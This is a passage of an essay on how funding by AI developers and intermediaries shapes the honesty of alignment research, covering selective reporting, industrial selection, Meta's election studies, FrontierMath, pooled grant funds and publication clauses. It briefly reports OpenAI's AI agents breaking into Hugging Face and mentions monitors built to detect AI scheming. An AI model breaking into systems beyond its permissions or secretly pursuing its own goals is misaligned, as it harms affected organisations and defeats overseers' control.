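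The sponsor has less need to trust the researcher's record if someone else runs the decisive test. An independent tester prepares prompts or models that the team has never seen and runs the finished monitor on them. The Inverse Scaling Prize organisers tested entries in this way, trying each one on private models. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) argues for new experiments that challenge a hypothesis, because AI agents can produce many plausible positive findings from existing data.

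The tester has to build a second set of tests, keep it secret and get access to suitable models. The sponsor must also limit how often a team can submit, because a team that submits ten equally good versions and publishes the best score gets the same 3-point gain as before. The simplest rule is to allow only one submission or to publish the score of every submission.

A secret test can also become less useful if the team trains on similar material. Singh and colleagues trained models on different amounts of data from Chatbot Arena and tested them on ArenaHard, a separate benchmark built from similar questions. Raising the Arena data from none to 70% of the training mixture lifted the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that the result does not apply to its leaderboard because ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions judged by a language model. The objection is fair, but many tests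 an alignment sponsor might use are also fixed question sets with automated graders.

Random replication is the strongest remedy and usually the most expensive. The sponsor picks some of its finished projects at random and pays another team to repeat the main experiment from the beginning. This can catch a false result even if the original team kept two sets of logs. It also deters researchers whose projects are never picked, if they have enough to lose. In the worked example, with the £200,000 bonus, presenting a null result as a positive one stops being profitable once the chance of losing the bonus to a replication reaches 62.5%. If exposure also cost the researcher £300,000 in future funding, a 25% chance would be enough.

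Penalties that large should be applied carefully, because honestly reported results sometimes fail to replicate. A replication with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect will miss it one time in five. The sponsor should therefore penalize a team for hiding runs, not for a result that failed to replicate. Some experiments cannot be repeated, for instance because the developer has withdrawn the model.

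*Credibility in Social and Personality Psychology* argues that replicating influential findings, particularly implausible ones, is more cost-effective than replicating everything. In alignment, these would include any finding that a developer or regulator uses to decide whether a model is safe to release. A sponsor could replicate all of those and a small random sample of the rest, so that even a team working on an obscure question knows its work might be checked.

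## What changes when the sponsor is a developer that will use the results

The remedies for selective reporting assume that the sponsor wants the truth and the researcher might hide it. But a developer that pays for research on its own models may not want the truth. Its interest in accurate results depends largely on how it plans to use them.

### Adopting, citing and taking credit

A developer that wants to adopt a method, for example by building a university's monitor into its product, has good reason to find out whether the method works, because a faulty monitor wastes its engineers' time and may harm its customers. The developer may still favour methods that are cheap to run, and may not want rivals to learn about a good one.

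Alternatively, the developer may want to cite a finding to a regulator or in a system card as evidence that a model is safe. A system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's capabilities, risks and safety tests. In that case the developer prefers a result that shows no problems, ideally from researchers with a reputation for independence.

A developer can also gain public credit for supporting research. It gets most of that credit when it announces the funding, before anyone has results. Well-known recipients and a large total increase the credit, but the findings hardly affect it unless they embarrass the company. A developer that mainly wants credit therefore has little reason to make each grant large enough for the researchers to answer their question.

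One grant can serve all these purposes, and a developer that cites a safeguard as evidence of safety will also suffer if the safeguard later fails. In the earlier example of a search for a flaw, a thorough search came back clean 60% of the time, including 10% in which it missed a real flaw. For a cursory search, the figures were 95% and 45%. Suppose a clean report is worth A to the developer. A flaw that the search misses costs it H on average, allowing for the chance that the flaw never comes to light. If the search finds the flaw, the developer fixes it cheaply but cannot publish a clean report. Its expected gain is:

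Thorough search: 0.60A − 0.10H
Cursory search: 0.95A − 0.45H

The developer prefers the thorough search only if H is greater than A. If a clean report is worth £2 million and an exposed flaw would cost £10 million, the chance of exposure has to be above 20%.

Developers should therefore be most interested in learning about failures that customers will notice quickly, such as a chatbot that leaks private data, and less interested in learning about those that are rare, appear years later or are hard to trace to one company. Legal liability raises H, which gives developers more reason to want the truth. A regulator that accepts any clean report, however weak the search, makes the cursory search more attractive.

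A developer can also want to know the truth without wanting others to know it. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) gives two older examples. Asbestos companies were among the first to notice that asbestos damaged their employees' lungs, and Exxon made very accurate predictions of global warming in the late 1970s, but they did not disclose what they knew.

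Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that technology companies can influence research on their products without committing fraud. The companies hold the data, pay for much of the research, and may face regulation because of its findings. The evidence is a collection of cases, mostly about social media, so it shows more about how influence can work than about how often it occurs. But an AI developer has the same advantages and can use them at every stage of a study, from the choice of researcher to the next grant.

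### Choosing the people and the questions

A developer can change what a field finds just by choosing whom to fund. Suppose a harm is present in every model that researchers study. Two equally large groups look for it, one with a method that detects it 30% of the time and the other with a method that does so 60% of the time. Together, they report the harm in 45% of their studies.

A developer likes the first group's method, perhaps because it is quick and cheap, and pays for enough staff and computing to triple the group's output. That group now produces three-quarters of the studies, and the share that reports the harm falls to:

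(3 × 30% + 1 × 60%) / 4 = 37.5%

A reader who counts the studies will think the harm is less common than before, even though nobody has altered a result or hidden a study. This effect, called industrial selection, can also work in the other direction. A developer that wanted to find and fix flaws might instead triple the second group's output, which would raise the share to 52.5%.

The effect can outlast the funding because productive groups train more students, who tend to keep the methods they learned. If three-quarters of the next generation use the first group's method, the share stays at 37.5% even if the developer stops paying. If the developer keeps tripling the output of everyone who uses that method, the share falls to 33%.

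The idea comes from *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017), which based it on a disaster in cardiology. Around 1980, researchers disagreed about how to test drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard counted deaths, which took years. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle measured whether the drugs made the heartbeat more regular, which took days or weeks. Drug companies funded researchers who used the quicker measure, and it gradually became the default, even among researchers without industry money. In 1989, a large randomised trial showed that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate, they had killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

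Morganroth had held the same views before the companies funded him, so their money did not change his mind. Winkle did change his mind, and the companies cancelled his contracts after he found signs of deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously.

Holman and Bruner then used a simulation to check whether selection alone could mislead a field. Their 20 simulated researchers compare two treatments, one of which succeeds 50% of the time and the other 45%. Each researcher's method makes the treatments look somewhat better or worse than they are. The researchers learn from their own results and each other's, and always test the treatment they currently think is better. A company pays for extra trials by anyone whose method makes the worse treatment look good enough. Occasionally a researcher leaves, and a newcomer copies the method of someone already there, most often a productive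 researcher.

The more the company spent, the less likely the group was to settle on the better treatment. The money could not change any simulated researcher's judgement, so selection must have caused the difference. The spending had no effect when all the researchers used the same method, because the company then had nothing to choose between.

Public money can make the problem worse. In the simulation, a public funder that supported the most productive researchers ended up giving more money to those the company had already made productive. In the example with two groups, suppose a public funder can pay for as much work as one group originally did. If it gives all the money to the group with more publications, the share of studies that report the harm falls further, from 37.5% to 36%. If it ignores the work that the company paid for, it will see two equal groups and split the money between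 them, and the share will rise to 39%. Reviewers might reasonably object to ignoring good work because of who paid for it.

Alignment researchers have a remedy that cardiologists lacked, which is to plant the same flaws in a model and count how many each method finds. A reader who knows that one method finds 30% of them and the other 60% can allow for the difference, whichever group publishes more. Even a rough comparison would be better than counting papers.

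A developer can also choose which questions get studied. Companies have long paid for sound research that draws attention away from their products. Coca-Cola, for example, funded studies on exercise and obesity. Bak-Coleman and colleagues think social media companies did something similar by supporting research on how users behave rather than on how the platforms work. An AI developer could fund many studies of how criminals misuse chatbots and few of how its own training methods produce deception. Each study might be excellent, and the choice might just reflect what the company's staff find interesting.

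### Different standards for benefits and harms

The choice of a statistical threshold can also favour a sponsor. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that Meta's researchers used a lenient 10% significance threshold in a study of Facebook's benefits for well-being, and the usual 5% in studies showing that the platform increased voter turnout. Meta's studies of possible harm, conducted with academics around the 2020 American election, corrected more strictly for the number of outcomes tested.

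In one of these, votes for Donald Trump were 2.6% lower among people who had stopped using the platform. The p-value was 0.015, well below 0.05, but the correction raised it to 0.076, so the researchers did not count the result as significant. It would have been significant under the standard that Meta's researchers had applied to benefits.

Correcting for many outcomes is good practice, and the strict studies may well be the better ones. The studies also had different authors, so the pattern doesn't show that anyone chose a threshold to suit Meta. But for anyone reading the studies together, the difference in standards makes benefits easier to establish than harms. The same could happen with an AI safeguard if researchers used a lenient test for whether it blocks dangerous answers and a strict one for whether it blocks harmless ones.

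The length of a study matters too. Many experiments on social media ask people to stop using a platform for a few weeks. If a harm such as depression builds up over years of use, a short break may not reverse it, and the experiment will show little effect. Similarly, a safety test of single conversations cannot reveal a failure that appears only after an AI agent has worked on a task for several days.

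### Independence by permission

A developer has the most power over research that needs its model or its data. Researchers in Social Science One, an earlier data-sharing programme, waited almost two years for data from Facebook. After they had written several papers, it emerged that the data left out nearly half the users whose political preferences Facebook had identified. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say there is no sign that the omission was deliberate, but the researchers had no other source to check the data against.

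The terms of access can also prevent researchers from answering some questions. In a more recent programme, Meta is giving four laboratories data on teenage users, but the laboratories cannot ask for the content those teenagers saw. Meta's own research had found that 10.5% of what teenagers with body-image problems saw was related to eating disorders, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers. The outside laboratories could not find this difference with the data they will receive.

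The best-documented collaboration of this kind is between Meta and a group of academics during the 2020 US election. Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed it for three years. He attended about 350 online meetings, conducted 41 interviews with Meta's researchers and members of the academic team, and had access to emails and drafts. *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (Hendrix, 2023) is an interview with him from just after the collaboration's first four papers came out.

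The academics had more protection than most researchers who work with a company. Meta paid for the study, but they took no money from the company. They had the final say over the research design, the interpretation of the results and the wording of the papers. They also preregistered the studies, and Meta had no right to approve the papers before publication, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. The Columbia Journalism Review reported that Wagner and several of the researchers said Meta had provided almost all the data the academics asked for and had not tried to influence the work.

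Meta could still refuse a request on privacy or legal grounds, and it would not let the academics test new features that might have changed how Facebook worked. Its employees handled the raw data, while the academics checked the code and sometimes watched the analysis on a shared screen. Meta also restricted the choice of academics to people who had already worked with it through Social Science One.

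The academics could ask only for data they knew about. Former Meta employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. One team asked for data on who was connected to whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that the team could have had network data, because another team on the project was using a different kind of it. Wagner could not tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding.

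Meta also influenced the order in which the papers appeared. Its researchers recommended finishing the experiments on the platform first, and told Wagner that they expected these to show the smallest effects. The academics had their own reason to agree, because the experiments were the quickest to analyse. The first headlines then suggested that Facebook had done little to polarise Americans. Nick Clegg, Meta's head of public affairs, issued a statement that claimed more than the papers did, and *Science* objected to it. The academics had persuaded Meta not to release the statement before the papers.

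Wagner concluded that the studies were rigorous and trustworthy but that the project should not be a model for others. The academics had "independence by permission", meaning they were free within limits that Meta set and could have made narrower.

### When the system changes during the study

A year later, a dispute broke out over one of the four papers. In an experiment from 24 September to 23 December 2020, Andrew Guess and colleagues had compared Facebook's usual algorithmic feed with a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. Untrustworthy content made up a 40.9% smaller share of the algorithmic feed than of the chronological one.

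During those months, Meta introduced 63 emergency changes to its algorithm to limit false claims about the election. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) used another set of Meta's data to estimate their effect. Untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% during a period that overlapped with the experiment. Readers of the experiment's paper might therefore have credited Facebook's ordinary algorithm with an effect that came partly from temporary measures.

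By a rough calculation, if the changes caused the whole 24% drop and affected only the algorithmic feed, the ordinary algorithm would have shown about 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, instead of 41% less. The true figure could be quite different, because the two studies defined untrustworthy content differently and did not cover exactly the same dates.

The original researchers replied that they had compared the chronological feed with the algorithm in use at the time, and that readers should not apply the result to other periods. They said their overall conclusions still held, and pointed out that they had warned in the paper that a different algorithm might give different results. This is a fair defence of the experiment, since both groups of users were on Facebook during the same months. But knowing that the algorithm changed halfway through is much more useful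 to a reader than a general warning.

People also disagreed about whether Meta had hidden the changes. Meta told the editor of *Science* that it had been open about them. Wagner said Facebook had announced them publicly but the researchers had not discussed them much. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call the changes secret. Bagchi and colleagues say more cautiously that the public does not know the timing and exact effects of most of them, which seems the fairest description. *Science* published an editorial to tell the paper's readers about the concerns, as Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing* reported.

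The argument continued in another journal in 2025. In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025) agreed that companies have too much power over data but rejected the claim that the researchers had let Meta control how they coded their variables. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* answered that academics who rely on a platform's own classifiers and categories produce findings that others cannot replicate. It also objected that none of the original papers explicitly mentioned the emergency changes.

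Nobody has shown that Meta made the changes to influence the study, and the election gave it an obvious reason to make them. Still, a similar problem could arise in alignment research, because developers often update their models and the filters around them. A university team that tests a safeguard through a developer's online service may not know that the developer tightened a filter partway through the study. The team could ask the developer to keep the model and filters unchanged during the study, or at least to supply a dated list of changes.

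The dispute also shows a limit of preregistration. The academics registered their plans, but nobody required Meta to register changes to Facebook. A registered report has a similar weakness when the sponsor already holds the data. The company can analyse the data privately and propose the study only if it likes the answer. The journal then promises to publish the study before the academics have seen the result, which the company already knows.

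### Who knew that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath

A sponsor that controls publication can also control whether anyone may mention the sponsor. In November 2024, the research non-profit Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models. FrontierMath measures ability, not safety, but it shows what can go wrong when a developer pays for a test that will be used on its own models.

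OpenAI had funded Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark and could see most of the problems and solutions. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with around 2% for earlier models. Epoch AI acknowledged OpenAI's support in a new version of its paper at about the same time. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying.

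The arrangement became widely known in January 2025, when a contractor for Epoch AI complained about it on the forum LessWrong. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, replied that the contract had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing the funding or OpenAI's access until around the launch of o3. He admitted Epoch AI had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems.

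Epoch AI then said that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned, and that a separate set of 50 was being prepared for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. Epoch AI also promised to tell future contributors more clearly at the start who was paying and who would have access to their work.

There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke its promise, but the agreement was verbal, so outsiders had no way to check. For about a month after the o3 announcement, most readers judged the score without knowing that OpenAI had paid for the test and seen most of the answers. The contributors also had no chance to decide whether they wanted to work for OpenAI. If a safety benchmark had the same arrangement, a developer could tune a model to pass it, and a regulator might accept the score as independent evidence.

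### Small grants and the hope of another

A researcher who wants more money or access from a developer has a reason not to offend it. Winkle's cancelled contracts show what can happen to one who does, though most sponsors never need to cancel a contract. The academics in the 2020 election project qualified because they had worked with Meta before, so anyone who hopes for a similar invitation has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. This pressure may be stronger in alignment research than in most fields, because a laboratory may have to abandon several students' projects at once if a developer withdraws access to an unreleased model.

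A developer can also create this hope cheaply by giving small grants to many people. In December 2025, OpenAI offered up to $2 million for studies of AI and mental health, in grants of $5,000 to $100,000, with the stated purpose of supporting research on AI safety and well-being. Matias and Epps (2025), in *Beware of OpenAI's 'Grantwashing' on AI Harms*, called the programme "grantwashing", meaning that a company gives a token sum to research that is bound to fail because the company withholds the information and resources the researchers need.

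Matias and Epps, who study technology and its effects on people, base their case partly on the size of the grants. The median research project grant from the US National Institute of Mental Health was $642,918 in 2024, more than six times OpenAI's maximum grant. They also say OpenAI was withholding the data researchers needed most, its records of how people use its products. OpenAI announced the grants a week after its lawyers argued in court that it was not to blame for a California teenager's suicide.

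Matias and Epps are probably right that $100,000 will not pay for a large study of patients. One AI researcher interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) had estimated that a single neuroscience study of how people interact with AI would cost $300,000. But Matias and Epps go too far when they say that studies with so little money will inevitably be inconclusive. A small grant can pay for a pilot study, a set of interviews or a new analysis of existing data. The stronger objection is that OpenAI withheld its usage records, a problem that a larger grant would not have solved.

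A researcher who takes a developer's money can lose some people's trust, even if the study is good. Matias and Epps found in their own work that grieving families who blame technology companies refuse to talk to scientists who take those companies' money. A researcher who accepts $5,000 may therefore lose access to the people she most needs to interview. Lawyers and politicians may also question her independence if she later gives expert evidence.

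The announcement does not show whether OpenAI wanted knowledge or credit. A better test would be whether it later gives the recipients usage data and changes its products in response to their findings. Matias and Epps propose that AI companies spend 3–5% of their research budgets on independent safety research. The Human Genome Project set aside a similar share for studying the ethical and social effects of genetics.

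### What researchers would lose without it

Refusing developers' money and help would make some research impossible. Wagner thought the academics could not have written many of their papers without Meta. No other partner could have let them change what users saw on Facebook and then survey those users several times. Alignment researchers similarly depend on developers when they need an unreleased model or, as METR did, a model's raw chain of thought.

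A developer's staff can also improve the research. Wagner found that Meta's researchers readily suggested methods and argued about them with the academics, who made the final choice. In alignment, a developer's staff know which failures appear in real use and which the company has already fixed. Without that knowledge, a university team could spend a year on a problem that no current model has.

Developers can also put a useful result into practice faster than anyone else. If a new monitor works, the company that trained the model can install it within weeks, while a foundation or a government can only recommend it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues do not want to separate industry and academia completely, partly because collaboration helps turn academic ideas into products and policies.

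Researchers have mixed views of industry research. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 people who work on AI safety and ethics, and interviewed 17, mainly about the use of studies with human participants. A policy manager at a European non-profit worried that much of the evidence comes from companies with a commercial reason to make their models look robust, and that people trust it because those companies employ the best scientists. Others also doubted the rigour and neutrality of industry research, but valued the companies' talent and real-world usage data.

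The distrust is mutual. A student working on technical safety suspected that the AI safety community is prejudiced against universities because it thinks much of the good research has come from elsewhere. An academic who studies AI governance thought companies doing risky research should adopt more academic standards instead of relying on internal tests.

These interviews show what some researchers think, but they don't establish which research is more reliable. About 71% of the survey's respondents worked in academia, and only one of the 17 interviewees worked in industry, so companies' views are largely missing. Bo and colleagues recommend closer partnerships between universities and companies, with non-profits as neutral intermediaries. The non-profits would keep commercial interests from directing the research while preserving access to the companies' data.

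## Routing a developer's money through an intermediary

A government body or a non-profit can stand between a developer and a university, so that researchers benefit from the company's money without having to deal with the company. This intermediary may choose the projects, pay for them or supervise them. Five questions help to show how much protection it gives:

- Who supplies the money, and how much does each donor give?
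- Who chooses the projects?
- Who supervises the researchers?
- Who sees the results first?
- Who decides whether the fund continues?

A developer that leaves every decision about projects to the intermediary can still stop giving. Suppose a researcher has a finding that would embarrass a company, and publishing it would make the company 20 percentage points more likely to withdraw its money. If the company pays her laboratory directly, her chance of losing the grant also rises by 20 points. If the company instead supplies 21% of a pooled fund, its withdrawal forces the fund to cut 21% of its projects. Provided the fund chooses those projects without considering whose work prompted the withdrawal, her chance of losing the grant rises by only about 4 points (0.2 × 21%).

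The fund's managers now face much of the pressure. If the fund is worth £27 million, publication costs it about £1.1 million on average, so the managers may avoid awkward projects in the next round. The researcher loses her protection if the fund assigns each donor's money to particular projects and the company pays for hers. She also loses it if developers supply the whole fund and her finding makes all of them want to withdraw.

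### Auditors paid from a common pool

The strongest evidence that payment arrangements affect honesty comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants. Normally, each plant chose and paid the private auditor who measured its emissions and reported them to the state regulator, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing the client.

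The researchers picked about half of the plants at random and changed several rules for them at once. They assigned auditors to these plants at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technicians repeated some of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their readings were.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%. Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the worst polluters accounted for most of the reduction. Because the researchers introduced the changes together, the experiment cannot show how much a central pool would have achieved without the repeat measurements.

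Paying from a pool is the easiest of these changes to copy in research. For an agreed safety test on a finished model, a fund could also choose the tester at random from a list of qualified laboratories. It would draw again for each model, so that a developer could not reward a lenient tester with more work. Random assignment makes little sense for open-ended research, where the fund is usually paying for a particular team's idea.

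Some work is also easier to recheck than other work. Technicians can remeasure a chimney's emissions fairly cheaply, and a second laboratory can rerun a fixed test on the same version of a model. But repeating a long training experiment may cost as much as the original, so a fund could afford to repeat only a few.

The largest difference is that the plants had to accept an audit, whereas a developer can refuse to give a randomly chosen laboratory access to its model, or leave the fund. A regulator could also punish the plants if an honest auditor reported high emissions. A developer that faces no penalty for a bad safety report has less reason to fix the problem, so a fund that copied the Gujarat rules might make reports more honest without making models safer.

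### Who chose the Alignment Project's grants

UK AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services were among the first backers, along with Schmidt Sciences and several government bodies. By February 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and others had joined, bringing the total to £27 million. OpenAI's £5.6 million was about 21% of the total, but nearly half of the £12 million added since the launch. UK AISI's February announcement gives an amount only for OpenAI, so outsiders cannot calculate the developers' combined share.

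The institute's staff did most of the selecting. More than 800 teams applied, and the institute's "research sponsors", the specialists who later advise and supervise the teams, scored the eligible applications. The institute shortlisted 101 teams, eliminating at least 87% of applicants. The sponsors then helped the shortlisted teams improve their proposals. A separate panel assessed the full applications, a selection board made the final decisions, and 60 projects received money.

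Keeping specialists off the panel stops them from voting for proposals they helped to write, but it doesn't bring independent judgement into the first stage, where selection was much stricter. A team whose approach the institute's specialists considered hopeless would probably never have reached the panel.

OpenAI wrote in February 2026 that its money did not influence the selection process and only increased the number of "already-vetted" projects the fund could support. However, the UK AI Security Institute had told applicants in August 2025 that certain funders "may apply additional scoring methodologies", and its *How to apply* allowed each funder to score full applications by its own criteria.

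The dates mostly support OpenAI. The institute wrote these rules about six months before OpenAI's grant became public, so they probably referred to earlier backers, which included Anthropic. On 27 November 2025, Irving (2025), then the institute's chief scientist, wrote on social media that he and his colleagues had reviewed the applications and found about 100 that were very promising. He asked donors to fill a funding gap of £13 million to £17 million. OpenAI's money covered between a third and two-fifths of that gap. The company very likely had no part in drawing up the shortlist.

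What happened between the shortlist and the final 60 is less clear. OpenAI said it had not influenced the "existing process", but that process already allowed funders to score applications, so OpenAI could have scored some without contradicting itself. The more natural reading of the statement is that it accepted the institute's choices. UK AISI could settle this by publishing which funders scored applications and which funder paid for each project.

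The second of these facts also matters to the researchers. A university signs its agreement with "the funder(s)", and UK AISI warned that funders other than the government might set different terms. Limits on publication could also depend on the source of the money. The fund may therefore be less unified than its name suggests, and a researcher whose agreement is with one donor has less protection than the 4-point figure implies. Before signing, she should ask which donor is paying for her project.

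The arrangement looks better on supervision, because teams report to the institute and not to the donors. The institute could still share results with a donor early, so a university that objects to this should ask for a rule against it.

The fund also has expert advisers, who guide its research focus. The advisers UK AISI lists include Buck Shlegeris, chief executive of the non-profit Redwood Research, and Yoshua Bengio, whose organisation LawZero received one of the 60 grants. Another adviser, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. None of this shows that an adviser influenced an award, and the institute said it would consider conflicts of interest from the first stage of assessment. Alignment is a small field, so a fund that excluded everyone with a connection to a donor or an applicant would struggle to find experts. Publishing who withdrew from which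 decisions would be more practical.

### What happened to the second round

UK AISI does not say on its website why the second round, promised for summer 2026, is now unlikely. In June, Irving and two colleagues from the institute's alignment team, who had run the fund, founded a new research organisation with researchers from Timaeus, a non-profit that studies how neural networks learn. More of the institute's alignment researchers are joining the organisation, which was first called Sequent and is now called Resolution. These departures are the most plausible explanation for the missing second round, though Resolution's founders do not connect the two. The fund relies on specialists to score hundreds of applications and talk to grantees every month, so it would be hard to run without them.

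In July, Resolution received $160 million from the philanthropy Coefficient Giving, as it reported in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called this its biggest grant for technical AI safety so far, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). The grant was more than four times the Alignment Project's £27 million, which was worth about $36 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used for its own grant.

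This may be a good use of the money. Resolution's founders want theorists and engineers to work together every day, which is difficult for 60 teams spread across many universities. They also chose not to join a developer, partly so that they could speak out if alignment proves harder than expected. But Resolution plans to do research with its own staff, 40 to 80 people within two years, and has said only that it may explore passing grants on to others. University researchers who were waiting for the second round have lost one large intermediary.

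Existing grantees may also have a problem, because many of their projects were due to last 6 to 24 months and some of the specialists who helped design them have presumably left. A new supervisor might judge the work more objectively because they didn't help plan it, but one who doesn't know the project will find it harder to notice when a team has left something out.

### A fund run by the developers' own association

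The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* names 11 recipients, who share more than $5 million of the developers' pooled money. The average grant is roughly $450,000, less than the Alignment Project's average of about £450,000. The fund had asked for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, synthetic content and the testing of AI agents.

A researcher whose work annoys one member of the Forum has some protection, because the other members may want the fund to continue. She has much less if her work threatens all of them, for example by showing that companies weaken their safety tests when a rival is about to release a model. The Forum's choice of topics is sensible, since no developer wants its model to help someone build a biological weapon. But it also concentrates the fund's calls for proposals on dangers that the companies are happy to see studied, and industrial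 selection can begin this way.

One recipient, Apollo Research, is building monitors that check the outward behaviour of AI agents for signs of scheming (an AI system secretly pursuing its own goals). Apollo is also one of the four organisations whose staff OpenAI admitted to its labs as assessors. The grant may well have made Apollo a better assessor, but readers of its assessments should still know that it has received money from the developers' association. The Forum deserves credit for publishing the list.

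### Paying mathematicians to check a company's results

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by one of its internal models. Nine days later, the Simons Foundation, a philanthropy that supports mathematics and basic science, announced a $15 million programme with OpenAI and Anthropic to help mathematicians examine such work. NDTV's *Simons Foundation, Anthropic, OpenAI Commit Rs 142 Crore To Help Mathematicians* (2026) reports that the two companies committed $5 million each. Anthropic's share includes computing and access to its model Claude. The remaining $5 million presumably comes from the foundation. The foundation manages the programme's money and will award it partly through an open call for proposals.

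OpenAI wants some of its contribution to help mathematicians study the results it has just published. A company paying for checks on its own work is less of a concern for proofs than it would normally be, because others can confirm any error. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of its manuscripts the day after releasing them because of a sign error. Some of the remaining 719 have no version that a computer can check, and OpenAI warns that these may contain further errors.

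The money is more likely to affect what mathematicians work on. A specialist who spends two months understanding one of OpenAI's proofs has less time for her own problems, and her work also makes the result better known. If applicants choose which manuscripts to study, they will prefer the most impressive ones, and the public may think too highly of the rest. Following the example of Gujarat, the foundation could pick some manuscripts at random, assign each to a qualified mathematician and publish how many contained serious errors.

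It should also be careful with the free AI tools the companies provide. A mathematician who checks a proof with the model that wrote it may miss the same mistake the model missed. Using a rival's model, or a program that checks each step, would reduce that risk.

Exame's *OpenAI destina US$ 5 milhões para estudar matemática produzida por IA* (2026) reports that, before the programme began, OpenAI consulted an independent group at the Institute for Advanced Study, an American research centre, about how to release the results. The Simons programme gives outsiders more power because the foundation makes the awards. The foundation also has its own fortune, so it could keep supporting this work on a smaller scale if either company lost interest.

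### Philanthropy that depends on AI wealth

Foundation funding can leave an indirect conflict of interest even when it avoids a direct one. After OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research as one of two outside investigators. Stan reports that Redwood is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. That grant is about as large as the Alignment Project's entire first round.

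The fortune of Coefficient's main donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, comes from Facebook, but Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. Berger expects AI wealth to add $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, which he says would be four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. Stan had not independently verified this forecast. She concludes that the money for scrutinising AI companies is coming to depend on what those companies are worth.

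In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) makes a broader complaint about the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that wants developers to use "meaningfully independent" evaluators. He found that many of its members receive money from charities whose donors have invested in AI companies, and that staff move between the companies, the charities and the evaluators. One evaluator's chief executive had previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and worked for a philanthropy that funds AI safety.

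Bak-Coleman judges whether these connections matter using a test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy. METR asks its staff to write down the details of any conflict and consider whether a reasonable outsider who read them would trust the assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman suggests imagining the same structure with BP and Shell as the companies and a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" in between, which would make most people suspicious.

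The comparison is persuasive about how the funding looks, but it is weaker evidence of actual influence, because Bak-Coleman maps connections without showing that any of them changed a finding. Many of the charities also fund AI safety because they fear what the companies are building, which was not why oil companies paid for research. Bak-Coleman expects defenders to point out that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles, and answers that the structure matters more than anyone's intentions. That seems too strong, because a donor who can no longer profit personally from the shares has a weaker conflict of interest than one who can, although the charity's budget still depends on the share price.

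Which findings would hurt a foundation's donors depends on what they own. If they own shares in Anthropic, a damaging report on OpenAI might even help them, because the two companies compete. They would lose most from a finding that threatened the whole industry, such as evidence that no current method can make very capable models safe. Funding from AI wealth is therefore a greater concern when an evaluator reassures readers about the industry as a whole than when it criticises one company.

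Even if no donor ever interferes, a serious accident might halve the value of AI companies, and philanthropists whose wealth was in those companies would have less to give just when the public most wanted independent investigators. Conversely, rising valuations would provide more money for scrutiny as the industry grew. An evaluator can save some of the money from good years to soften the bad ones, but few grants allow this.

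The organisations in this section also depend on each other. Coefficient funds both Redwood, whose chief executive advises the Alignment Project, and Resolution, whose founders include the people who ran the Alignment Project. These overlaps may reflect how few experts there are. But a researcher who falls out with one funder may find that the next one asks the same people for advice, so having several funders protects her less than it would if they had different advisers.

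Donors could reduce these problems by giving up control of the money earlier. A developer could pay five years' funding into an account that the intermediary controls and give up any right to take it back. In the example at the start of this section, the company would have nothing to withdraw until the five years were nearly over. OpenAI's grant to the Alignment Project supported only the round already in progress, so it gave the fund no such security. A foundation could sell enough AI shares to cover several years of grants to evaluators. If the shares kept rising, the foundation would have less to give away than if it had kept them.

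## Writing the clauses on publication, access and ownership

Even when an intermediary pays the salaries, a university may need an agreement with the developer before its researchers can use an unreleased model or private data. The university should settle the wording before the work starts, because a team that has spent a year on a project cannot easily abandon it over a bad clause. It also has to read the clauses together, because a contract might promise the right to publish but give the developer ownership of everything the team would need to publish. The university's lawyers would have to adapt any sample wording to local law.

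### Publication and prior review

A sponsor's first draft might read:

> The Researcher will not publish any results without the Sponsor's written approval, which the Sponsor will not unreasonably withhold.

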